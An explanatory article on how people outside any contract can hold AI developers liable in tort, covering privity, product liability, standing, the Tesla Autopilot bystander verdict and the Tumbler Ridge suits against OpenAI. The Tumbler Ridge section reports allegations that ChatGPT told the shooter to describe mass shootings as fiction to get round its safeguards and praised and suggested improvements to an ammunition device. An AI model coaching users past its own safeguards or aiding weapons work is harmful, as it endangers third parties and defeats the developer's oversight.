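# Accountability for AI harms to people outside any contract with the developer

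## What the law ordinarily gives a person with no contract

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, the victim's legal position depends a good deal on whether they had an agreement with the companies behind it. Users accept terms of service when they open an account, and paying customers have a contract of sale or a subscription. Businesses that build an AI model into their own service or use it in their work, called deployers, usually have a contract with the developer, the company that trained the model. A third party is a person or organisation that an AI system harms and that neither bought the system nor agreed to its terms.

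Third parties include a pedestrian hit by a partly automated car, the victim of a crime that somebody else planned with a chatbot, a woman whose photograph a stranger turns into a sexual image, and a company whose computers a model breaks into during testing. They also include a family in another country who never dealt with the company whose technology harmed them and who live far from the courts where it does business.

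People with no contract rely mostly on tort law, which lets someone who suffers a wrongful harm sue for compensation. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe tort as the law of duties, which people owe each other whether or not they agreed to them, and contract as the law of deals. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that tort law in the United States is mainly state law that judges have developed case by case. Besides compensating people for harm, tort law serves to deter it.

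### What contract leaves out

The agreement with the seller gives an unhappy customer several remedies. The seller may owe a refund, and a business customer may hold an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its losses if somebody else sues over what the AI system produced. The seller owes these only to the customer who made the agreement, so a pedestrian hit by a car that someone else bought cannot claim them.

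A clause that caps the developer's liability or sends disputes to private arbitration ordinarily does not bind someone who never accepted it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that this duty does not come from contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it.

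Customers can also put pressure on a developer without going to court, by leaving for a competitor, but third parties cannot. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, treats this as an ordinary market failure. Many harms from AI fall on people outside the transaction, so the developer does not bear all the harm its product causes and has too little reason to spend money on preventing it. The report gives the example of sexual imagery made without consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

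Suppose a developer trains a model and builds delivery robots around it, and a supermarket, the deployer, runs the robots on city pavements. A better camera would cost $200 per robot and, over the robot's life, cut the chance of a serious injury to a pedestrian from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If such an injury costs the victim $500,000 on average, the camera prevents 0.0008 × $500,000 = $400 of expected harm. That makes it worth buying, but a developer that pays for none of the injuries saves nothing by fitting it.

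In general, a precaution that costs *c* and lowers the probability of a harm *H* by Δ*p* pays for itself only if

*c* < *s* × Δ*p* × *H*,

where *s* is the share of victims' losses that the developer expects to pay. With the invented figures above, the developer buys the camera only if *s* is more than one half. Tort law, where it works, raises *s*. In theory, as Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, puts it, producers then take the precautions whose cost is justified by the damages they avert.

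### The fall of privity

For much of the nineteenth century, courts generally applied a rule of privity, under which only a party to the contract could sue over a defective product. The usual authority was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842. The court held that a man who had agreed to supply a mail coach was not liable to its driver, who was injured when the coach broke down because of hidden defects.

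American judges made exceptions to the rule that a seller or builder was liable only to the other party to the contract. In New York, a seller who mislabelled a poison and sold it to a druggist had to pay the druggist's customer, because a mislabelled poison was likely to harm anyone who got hold of it. In 1882 the state's highest court held a contractor liable to a painter's workmen when the scaffold he had built for them failed. It later held the maker of a restaurant's coffee urn liable when the urn exploded, and it was becoming harder to say when the rule still applied.

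In the case that overturned the rule, Buick sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson. The car collapsed while he was in it because the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Another company had made the wheel, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect, and Buick had not inspected it. Buick argued that it owed care only to its immediate buyer, the dealer.

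On Buick's argument in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), the company had to protect only the dealer who bought the car from it. Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, pointed out that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car. He held that a manufacturer has a duty to make a thing carefully, regardless of contract, if the thing is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when badly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Cardozo wrote of this obligation, "We have put its source in the law." The dissenting chief judge thought the ruling went further than any earlier decision of the court. He noted that the maker of the defective wheel had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels and that none had previously turned out to have bad wood.

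The law review article *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) quotes a standard textbook that credits the decision with substantially abolishing privity in negligence cases. The opinion was narrower than that description. MacPherson owned the car, and Cardozo wrote mainly about people who would use it. Sharkey counts the pedestrian's right to sue among the results of the case, but that right follows more from Cardozo's reasoning than from the facts. Cardozo also required the danger to be probable, "not merely possible", and expressly left open whether the maker of a component would owe the same duty as the maker of the finished product.

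The question about components matters for AI because a developer that licenses its model to a deployer is in a similar position to the wheel maker. Later courts have partly answered it. Sharkey cites a California Supreme Court ruling that the policies behind strict product liability also apply to component makers, and she concludes that a developer may be liable for a defective model inside somebody else's product.

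### Strict liability for bystanders

Under *MacPherson*, the victim still had to prove carelessness. California removed that burden for defective products in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. Under the *Greenman* rule, restated in *Shepard v. Superior Court*, a manufacturer is strictly liable (liable even if it was not careless) when it markets a product knowing that people will use it without inspection and a defect in it injures someone. Two years later the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements, endorsed strict liability towards a "user or consumer". It took no position on bystanders because no court had yet applied the rule to one.

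The gap closed quickly. In March 1962, Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon. Six weeks and 2,751 miles later, a driver behind her saw sparks under the Rambler. It swerved onto the wrong side of the road and hit a car belonging to Anna May Waters, who had no part in buying the Rambler. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose before the crash, and that at this mileage only bad fastenings or failed metal would explain it. The trial judge threw out both women's cases without letting the jury decide.

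Peters, joined by six other justices, reversed that decision for the California Supreme Court in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969). American Motors could not defend itself by arguing that it had promised Waters nothing, because strict liability came from the law and courts had already refused to let sellers reduce it by contract. Peters added that bystanders, if anything, deserve more protection than customers wherever injury to them is reasonably foreseeable. He used the market argument above as a reason for liability, since a customer can inspect the product and choose a reputable maker, while a bystander ordinarily can do neither. The retailer was liable too, partly because it may be the only business in the supply chain that a victim can reach.

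Other authorities also extend product liability beyond the buyer. The 1998 Restatement, reproduced in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, covers harm "to persons or property" and no longer mentions users or consumers. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines the field as liability for injury to "a buyer or third party".

### One accident and two claims

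Suppose one of the supermarket's delivery robots knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her hip. She can sue the developer in negligence. A defendant is liable in negligence if it owed someone a duty of care and harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. She must ordinarily prove four things.

- Duty. The developer had a duty of care towards her. For a machine that travels along pavements this is easy, since an injury to a pedestrian is the obvious danger.
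- Breach. The developer fell short of reasonable care, for instance by skipping tests in low sunlight that other robot makers run. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence.
- Cause. The accident would not have happened but for the skipped tests, and it was also close enough to them for the law's purposes. The second half of this is proximate cause, and it usually turns on whether the developer could have foreseen the injury. If a passer-by picked up the robot and threw it at her, the developer would argue that nobody could have foreseen it.
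- Damage. She suffered a loss that the law recognises. A broken hip qualifies. A café that lost an afternoon's trade because the police closed the pavement has suffered only pure economic loss, financial loss without injury to its own people or property, and the Congressional Research Service reports that courts are less willing to hear such claims in negligence.

She can also bring a product claim. She need not show that anyone was careless, but she must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury in both of the senses just described. The 1998 Restatement recognises defects of manufacture, design and warning. The robot has a manufacturing defect if a factory worker fitted its camera loosely, contrary to the intended design. It has a design defect if, for example, the software in every robot of the model fails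 to stop for people in low sunlight and a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the risk. The warning was inadequate if the developer knew about the sunlight problem and never told the supermarket to keep the robots indoors at dusk.

Sharkey explains that full strict liability now applies mainly to manufacturing defects. For design defects, most courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits, and for warnings they ask what was reasonable, so both tests closely resemble negligence. This probably limits how much strict liability can help people harmed by AI models. Copies of a model are normally identical, so a victim will seldom be able to show that one departed from its intended design and will have to challenge the design or the warnings instead.

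Not every injury involves a defect. The Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone knew, was working properly. Someone harmed by an AI system that did exactly what its user asked may also be unable to point to a defect.

It is also unclear whether software is a product. The robot plainly is one. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on standalone software as of May 2024, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. Sharkey argues that courts should consider the scale of the danger rather than whether the thing is tangible, and on that test she would count AI as a product.

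### What "no standing" can mean

Standing, in the strict sense, is the right to bring a case at all, though people often say that a victim "has no standing" when they mean one of several different obstacles. In US federal courts, plaintiffs must show that they have suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete injury of their own, that the defendant likely caused it, and that a judgment would likely remedy it. The leading recent authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

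TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold a service that compared only consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a match. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeal court cut to about $40 million. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to outside businesses had standing to sue over the alerts. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files. The risk that these might get out later could support a request for an injunction, if the risk was imminent and substantial, but could not by itself support a claim for damages.

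Critics object that this overrode a decision of Congress. *Standing and Privacy Harms* points out that Congress had expressly given these consumers a right to sue, and that the jury had found TransUnion at fault. The majority answered with a hypothetical in which a factory in Maine pollutes a neighbour's land in breach of federal law, and someone in Hawaii sues over it. In the majority's view, Congress cannot let the Hawaiian sue in federal court, because the pollution did not harm them. By the same logic, someone endangered but not hurt by a reckless AI release will usually get no damages in federal court, though state courts set their own rules on standing.

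Most victims of actual harm pass this test easily. Physical injury and lost money count, and so do damage to reputation and the disclosure of private information. What stops these victims is more often something else that goes by the same name:

- No legal claim fits the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of election interference, which is hard to translate into an injury to any one person's body or property.
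- No available court has power over the defendant, or the court that has it sends the case elsewhere. This is the usual trouble for victims abroad.
- The defendant cannot pay. A judgment for more than a developer is worth leaves some of the victims with nothing, and the threat of it deters the developer less than it should.

### Five questions

A third party who wants compensation from a developer therefore needs a yes to each of these questions:

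1. Is the harm one that the law recognises?
2. Did the developer owe this person care?
3. Can the victim trace the harm to the developer?
4. Will a court hear the claim?
5. Is there money to pay it?

Each answer of no lowers *s*, the share of the loss that the developer expects to bear. For the pedestrian with the broken hip, most of the questions are easy to answer. The third is harder because the developer holds the test records and the supermarket may have changed the robot's settings.

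The third question is also where the experts see the most trouble for general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing liability rules can adequately handle harm from such systems. Victims may struggle to connect an injury with a particular design choice, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread over the developer, the businesses that build applications on the model, the deployers and the users. AI agents that work with little human oversight add to the uncertainty. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called it very challenging to trace harm to the people responsible. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

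Court decisions could resolve some of this, but slowly. Most viable tort claims settle, which creates no precedent, and those that don't settle can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment.

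## A bystander killed by a car on Autopilot

On the evening of April 25, 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside his parked Chevrolet Tahoe at a junction in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving towards them in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is Tesla's name for two driver-assistance features, one that keeps the car in its lane and one that controls its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles per hour and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides Leon died and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

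Neither victim had bought the car or agreed to anything with Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company partly liable and awarded $243 million in damages against it. Drivers or their families had sued over Autopilot before, but this was the first of these cases in which the victims were third parties, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

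### The design and the warnings

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On that road, the cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator, which suspended the limit but left other parts of Autopilot running. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

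McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed, if he had looked up. He knew that watching the road was his job. He also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

Benavides Leon's sister Neima, acting for the estate, and Angulo brought four claims. Bloom dismissed the claims of negligent misrepresentation and defective manufacture, which left strict liability for the car's design and for its warnings. The plaintiffs said the design lacked three things:

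- A geofence, which is a limit in the software on where a feature will work. Tesla warned in the owner's manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on country roads like this one.
- A camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla relied on detecting hands on the wheel, and disabled Autopilot after repeated warnings, which it called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, put the car in park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use.
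- Automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had already recommended measures similar to the geofence and the better monitoring. It began looking into an earlier fatal Autopilot crash in 2016 and sent its recommendations to six carmakers, but Tesla did not respond.

Florida courts ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. They judge the design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that none of the three features was standard in 2019. They add that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for hazards that don't exist, and be hit from behind.

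Causation was probably the weaker part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs answered that he took his eyes off the road because he trusted the car. His own testimony gave that some support, and Bloom left the question to the jury. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she held that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible.

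Tesla also argued that its warnings could not have caused the crash because McGee never read the manual. Bloom let the warning claim go ahead partly because a driver might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. This kind of claim is always indirect for bystanders, who don't see the warnings. A better warning would have protected the couple only if McGee had obeyed it.

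### The missing crash data

After a crash, a Tesla normally packages what its sensors recorded into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla maintained for years that it had never received the snapshot from this crash. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, working from a copy, he found the file within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

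Tesla called this an honest mistake. The plaintiffs called it deliberate and asked Bloom either to give them judgment without a trial or to treat the defect as proven. She found in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that Tesla had possessed the file all along, but she granted the request only in part. Thadani and Siddiqui report that she did not find enough evidence of intent and that she ordered Tesla to repay the cost of recovering the data.

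The recovered video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes very roughly 160 feet of hard braking on a dry road, so immediate automatic braking might just have prevented the crash, while an alarm would have given McGee almost no time to react. The plaintiffs also said that radar had picked up the Tahoe from over 350 feet, nearly four seconds away. If so, an alarm would have been more useful. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video helped his side because it showed that an attentive driver could have reacted.

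### Dividing the damages

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million: $70 million for Angulo, and $35 million and $24 million in two awards to Benavides Leon's family. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla therefore owed

0.33 × ($70m + $35m + $24m) = $23.10m + $11.55m + $7.92m = $42.57m.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, money meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone.

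The remaining $86.43 million was McGee's share. He had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and few drivers could pay close to that much. In a state that kept the older rule of joint and several liability, the victims could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. Florida has largely abandoned that rule, so when a user is mostly to blame and has little money, the victim bears most of the loss.

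Punitive damages changed this result, and Tesla is trying to remove or reduce them. Florida law generally caps them at three times the compensation awarded. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the cap applies to its own $42.57 million, which gives $127.71 million. If the cap applied to the full $129 million it would be $387 million, and the award would stand. Tesla also argued that the U.S. Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation it owes. The possible outcomes, if the compensation itself stands, are these:

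| Punitive damages | Amount | Tesla pays in total | Total as a share of the $129m loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded | $200m | $242.57m | 188% |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71m | $170.28m | 132% |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $85.14m | 66% |
| None | $0 | $42.57m | 33% |

The last column corresponds to *s*, the share of victims' losses that a company expects to pay. The maker of the delivery robots in the earlier example would fit the better camera only if *s* was above one half. At 33%, it would not fit the camera even if every victim sued and won, and not all victims win. A company that expected to lose one such case in four, and to pay nothing in the others, would face an *s* of 47% with the jury's punitive award and 8% without it.

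### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), whose latest entry is dated July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of conduct close to manslaughter, and Tesla relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The jury may also have been punishing Tesla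 for its handling of the data. Bloom ruled that this had no bearing on punitive damages, but the jurors had already heard a great deal about it. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' own expert, told the press afterwards that she thought the data handling explained the award.

The business groups supporting Tesla also argue that the jury penalised it for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that other companies will respond by adding none. This assumes that Autopilot only made driving safer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, concluded after the crash that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it while doing too little to keep them attentive. If so, Autopilot also increased the risk to people outside the car.

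The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* adds that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can refile it.

Other victims may get paid without any ruling. In June 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

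### Why the bystanders could win

Death and physical injury are harms that every court recognises. People standing near a road are an obvious group for a carmaker to protect, and strict liability already covered bystanders. The plaintiffs could trace the crash to Tesla because the car recorded what it detected and the police kept the car's computers. Florida courts had jurisdiction over Tesla because it sold cars there. Tesla could also pay damages; the plaintiffs' lawyers put its net worth at about $77 billion.

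Even so, the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Angulo and Neima Benavides got it only by turning down a confidential settlement for what they called "a lot of money."

The claim could have been weaker if McGee had pressed the accelerator harder. He never pressed it more than a fifth of the way, and Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged until 1.65 seconds before impact. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which a Tesla ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had pushed the pedal all the way down and overridden Autopilot. The woman was as blameless as Benavides Leon, but her family would find it much harder to blame the software.

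### From a car to a language model

The Tesla system was driver-assistance software, not a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models). It was built into a car, and the plaintiffs could treat the whole car as the product. A jury's verdict also sets no precedent, and other judges need not follow Bloom's rulings. Still, a few points from the case probably apply to developers of language models.

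A user's fault need not end the claim against the company, even when the user is mostly to blame. A written restriction is also a weak defence if the software doesn't enforce it. Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on highways but let them use it elsewhere, much as a developer may forbid a use in its terms while its model still helps with it. McGee's 23 strikeouts also resemble an account that a developer's systems have flagged many times but no one has closed.

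Other parts of the case would be harder to repeat with a chatbot. McGee was careless, whereas many people who harm others with a chatbot mean to do it, and courts are more willing to hold the user solely responsible for a deliberate crime. Evidence would also be harder to get. The plaintiffs had the snapshot at trial only because the wrecked Tesla held a second copy of the data. A chatbot's records are normally on the developer's servers and in the user's account, and a third party controls neither. Recovering the data is getting harder even with cars, since greentheonly says he could not extract it from a similar crash today.

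### Whether a chatbot is a product

A claim like the one against Tesla also requires a product. Courts have long distinguished a physical thing from the information in it, and one third party has already lost her claim because of that distinction. New Jersey judges used a scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, to help decide which defendants to release before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the tool after a released defendant allegedly murdered her son. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeal court held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law because it was not a tangible object, the foundation did not distribute it commercially, and its recommendations were information.

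*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went the other way, at least at an early stage. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

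Under that approach, a victim's best argument is that the product lacked a feature, as the plaintiffs argued against Tesla. A missing age check or a missing block on a flagged account is a fault in how the app works. A complaint that the chatbot gave somebody dangerous advice is more like a complaint about the contents of a book, to which courts have usually refused to apply product liability.

Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. That matters to anyone harmed through a deployer's service, because the deployer may have far less money than the developer whose model it uses.

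No appeal court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Sewell was a user with an account, so Conway did not have to decide what the companies owed to people who had never opened the app.

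## Killings by chatbot users

Unlike the Tesla driver in Key Largo, someone who plans a killing while talking to a chatbot chooses to commit a crime, so the victims have to explain why a software company should pay for it. The largest group of lawsuits to raise this question follows a mass shooting on February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

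### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accepts much of the timeline. It banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police but did not. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting, when it went to the police itself. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

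The reason for that decision is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The plaintiffs also allege that Chris Lehane, who runs the company's public relations and policy work, or somebody under him, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. They make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and says the investigators report to Kwon himself.

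What ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar is also disputed. In autumn 2026, Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional, praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed as "super cute", and later suggested improvements to it. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco ordered the release of the chat logs, apart from narrow redactions such as advice about weapons. The release will let the public check some of these claims.

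OpenAI had wanted to keep the logs secret. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when a service may disclose its users' messages. Corley pointed out that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

That finding could help other third parties. Where the Act applies, it generally prevents civil plaintiffs from getting the contents of messages from the company that holds them. If it covered chatbots, many victims might never see the conversations that preceded an attack. Even a government can have trouble getting them without a lawsuit. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's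 chat history.

### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl brought the first suit in March 2026, in the British Columbia Supreme Court. Seven suits followed in San Francisco in April, on behalf of people killed or injured, and thirty more in September, from students, teachers and a principal who were at the school. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation. The province then filed its own suit in California.

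The families accuse OpenAI of negligence for failing to tell the police, of supplying a defective product, and of aiding and abetting the shooting. These claims depend on different facts, so the families could lose the claim about not telling the police and still win one based on ChatGPT's responses, or the reverse.

Some of the people who were at the school may have only psychological injuries, and courts are more cautious about those than about deaths and gunshot wounds. In California, someone who suffers shock from seeing another person hurt can usually sue only if the victim is a close relative, although people who were in danger themselves have a better claim. The province's spending as a result of the shooting is probably pure economic loss, so the province may need a statute that lets it recover the money.

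### The rule and the exception

Anglo-American law does not generally require anyone to stop another person's crime or to warn the victim. Someone who overhears a stranger planning a murder and tells no one has usually broken no legal duty. Colin Doyle, a professor at Loyola Law School, applied the same principle to the Tumbler Ridge suits, telling CBC News that the legal system generally disfavours making a company responsible for other people's independent actions.

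American courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. A prison, for example, must take reasonable care to control its prisoners. The best-known extension of the exception is the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. Moore asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational. The woman was Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her. Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police.

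The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this might mean warning the victim or calling the police. Most US states now recognise some version of this duty, according to Fortune (2026).

The *Tarasoff* court required a special relationship with either the victim or the person who threatened her. *Fortune* omits this requirement when it sums up the logic as special knowledge of a serious threat combined with the ability to do something about it. The campus police knew about the threat, but the court rejected the claim that they should have warned Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. So the Tumbler Ridge families cannot win on this ground merely by proving that OpenAI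 knew about the threat.

### Whether a chatbot company resembles a therapist

In its request to dismiss the cases, OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty to warn. The request became public on December 7, 2026, as IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reported. The comparison between OpenAI and a therapist depends on at least three premises, all of which OpenAI can contest.

A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, holds a licence and is paid to assess that patient's mind, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and has agreed to treat none of them. But many people tell ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist. Corley wrote that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health". OpenAI also could and did cut off Van Rootselaar's access, while Moore had little control over Poddar,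 who was a voluntary outpatient. This weakens the objection that OpenAI lacks control over its users.

Courts have been reluctant to find this kind of relationship online. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a website owed no duty to a user who died after buying heroin from another user he met there. The court stressed that the site's features treated all content alike and had not created the danger. OpenAI cannot fully rely on that reasoning, because ChatGPT writes its own replies and adapts them to the user.

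The claim that OpenAI knew of the threat is probably the plaintiffs' best premise. If OpenAI's investigators concluded that Van Rootselaar was a credible threat, the company had made the sort of determination that *Tarasoff* requires. If they did not, the families would find it harder to show that OpenAI should have reached that conclusion. Therapists can be judged against the standards of their profession, but no comparable profession exists for people who review chatbot conversations, so the plaintiffs would probably have to rely on OpenAI's own rules and on what other developers do.

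Poddar never named Tarasoff, but Moore could easily have worked out who she was. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if he got out. The county released him without telling the neighbours, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. California's highest court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because the threat was not against an identifiable person. A later California law limits therapists' duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

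If Van Rootselaar's June 2025 messages mentioned her school or her family, the victims might count as identifiable, since Tumbler Ridge has only about 2,400 people. If she wrote only about shooting people in general, *Thompson* is a serious problem for the plaintiffs.

The requirement of an identifiable victim makes less sense when the proposed remedy is calling the police. A therapist can't warn a victim whose identity nobody knows, but the police mainly need to know who the suspect is, and OpenAI may be able to tell them. Some states have dropped the requirement. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's highest court allowed a claim against a psychiatrist whose patient had made no threat against the people he later killed.

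The relationship is probably the hardest premise for the families to prove. An analysis on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that the *Tarasoff* duty is flexible enough to cover AI companies, but that courts must limit it according to the nature of the relationship with the user.

A bar may be a better comparison than a therapist. A Canadian bar that keeps serving an obviously drunk customer can be liable to a person he then hits while driving. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to extend this rule to the hosts of a private party, partly because a bar makes money from the drinking and can monitor how much its customers have had. OpenAI is also a business that can monitor its customers and stop serving them. However, the evidence that chatbots cause killings is much weaker than the evidence that alcohol causes road deaths.

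### What ChatGPT itself contributed

The families don't need a special relationship if they can show that OpenAI's own conduct made the shooting more likely. The rule against liability for other people's crimes protects those who merely fail to help, but not those who create the danger.

In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver, Ronald Weirum. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's highest court upheld a verdict against the station. The station had no relationship with Weirum, but it had encouraged the race and could have foreseen that somebody would drive recklessly to win.

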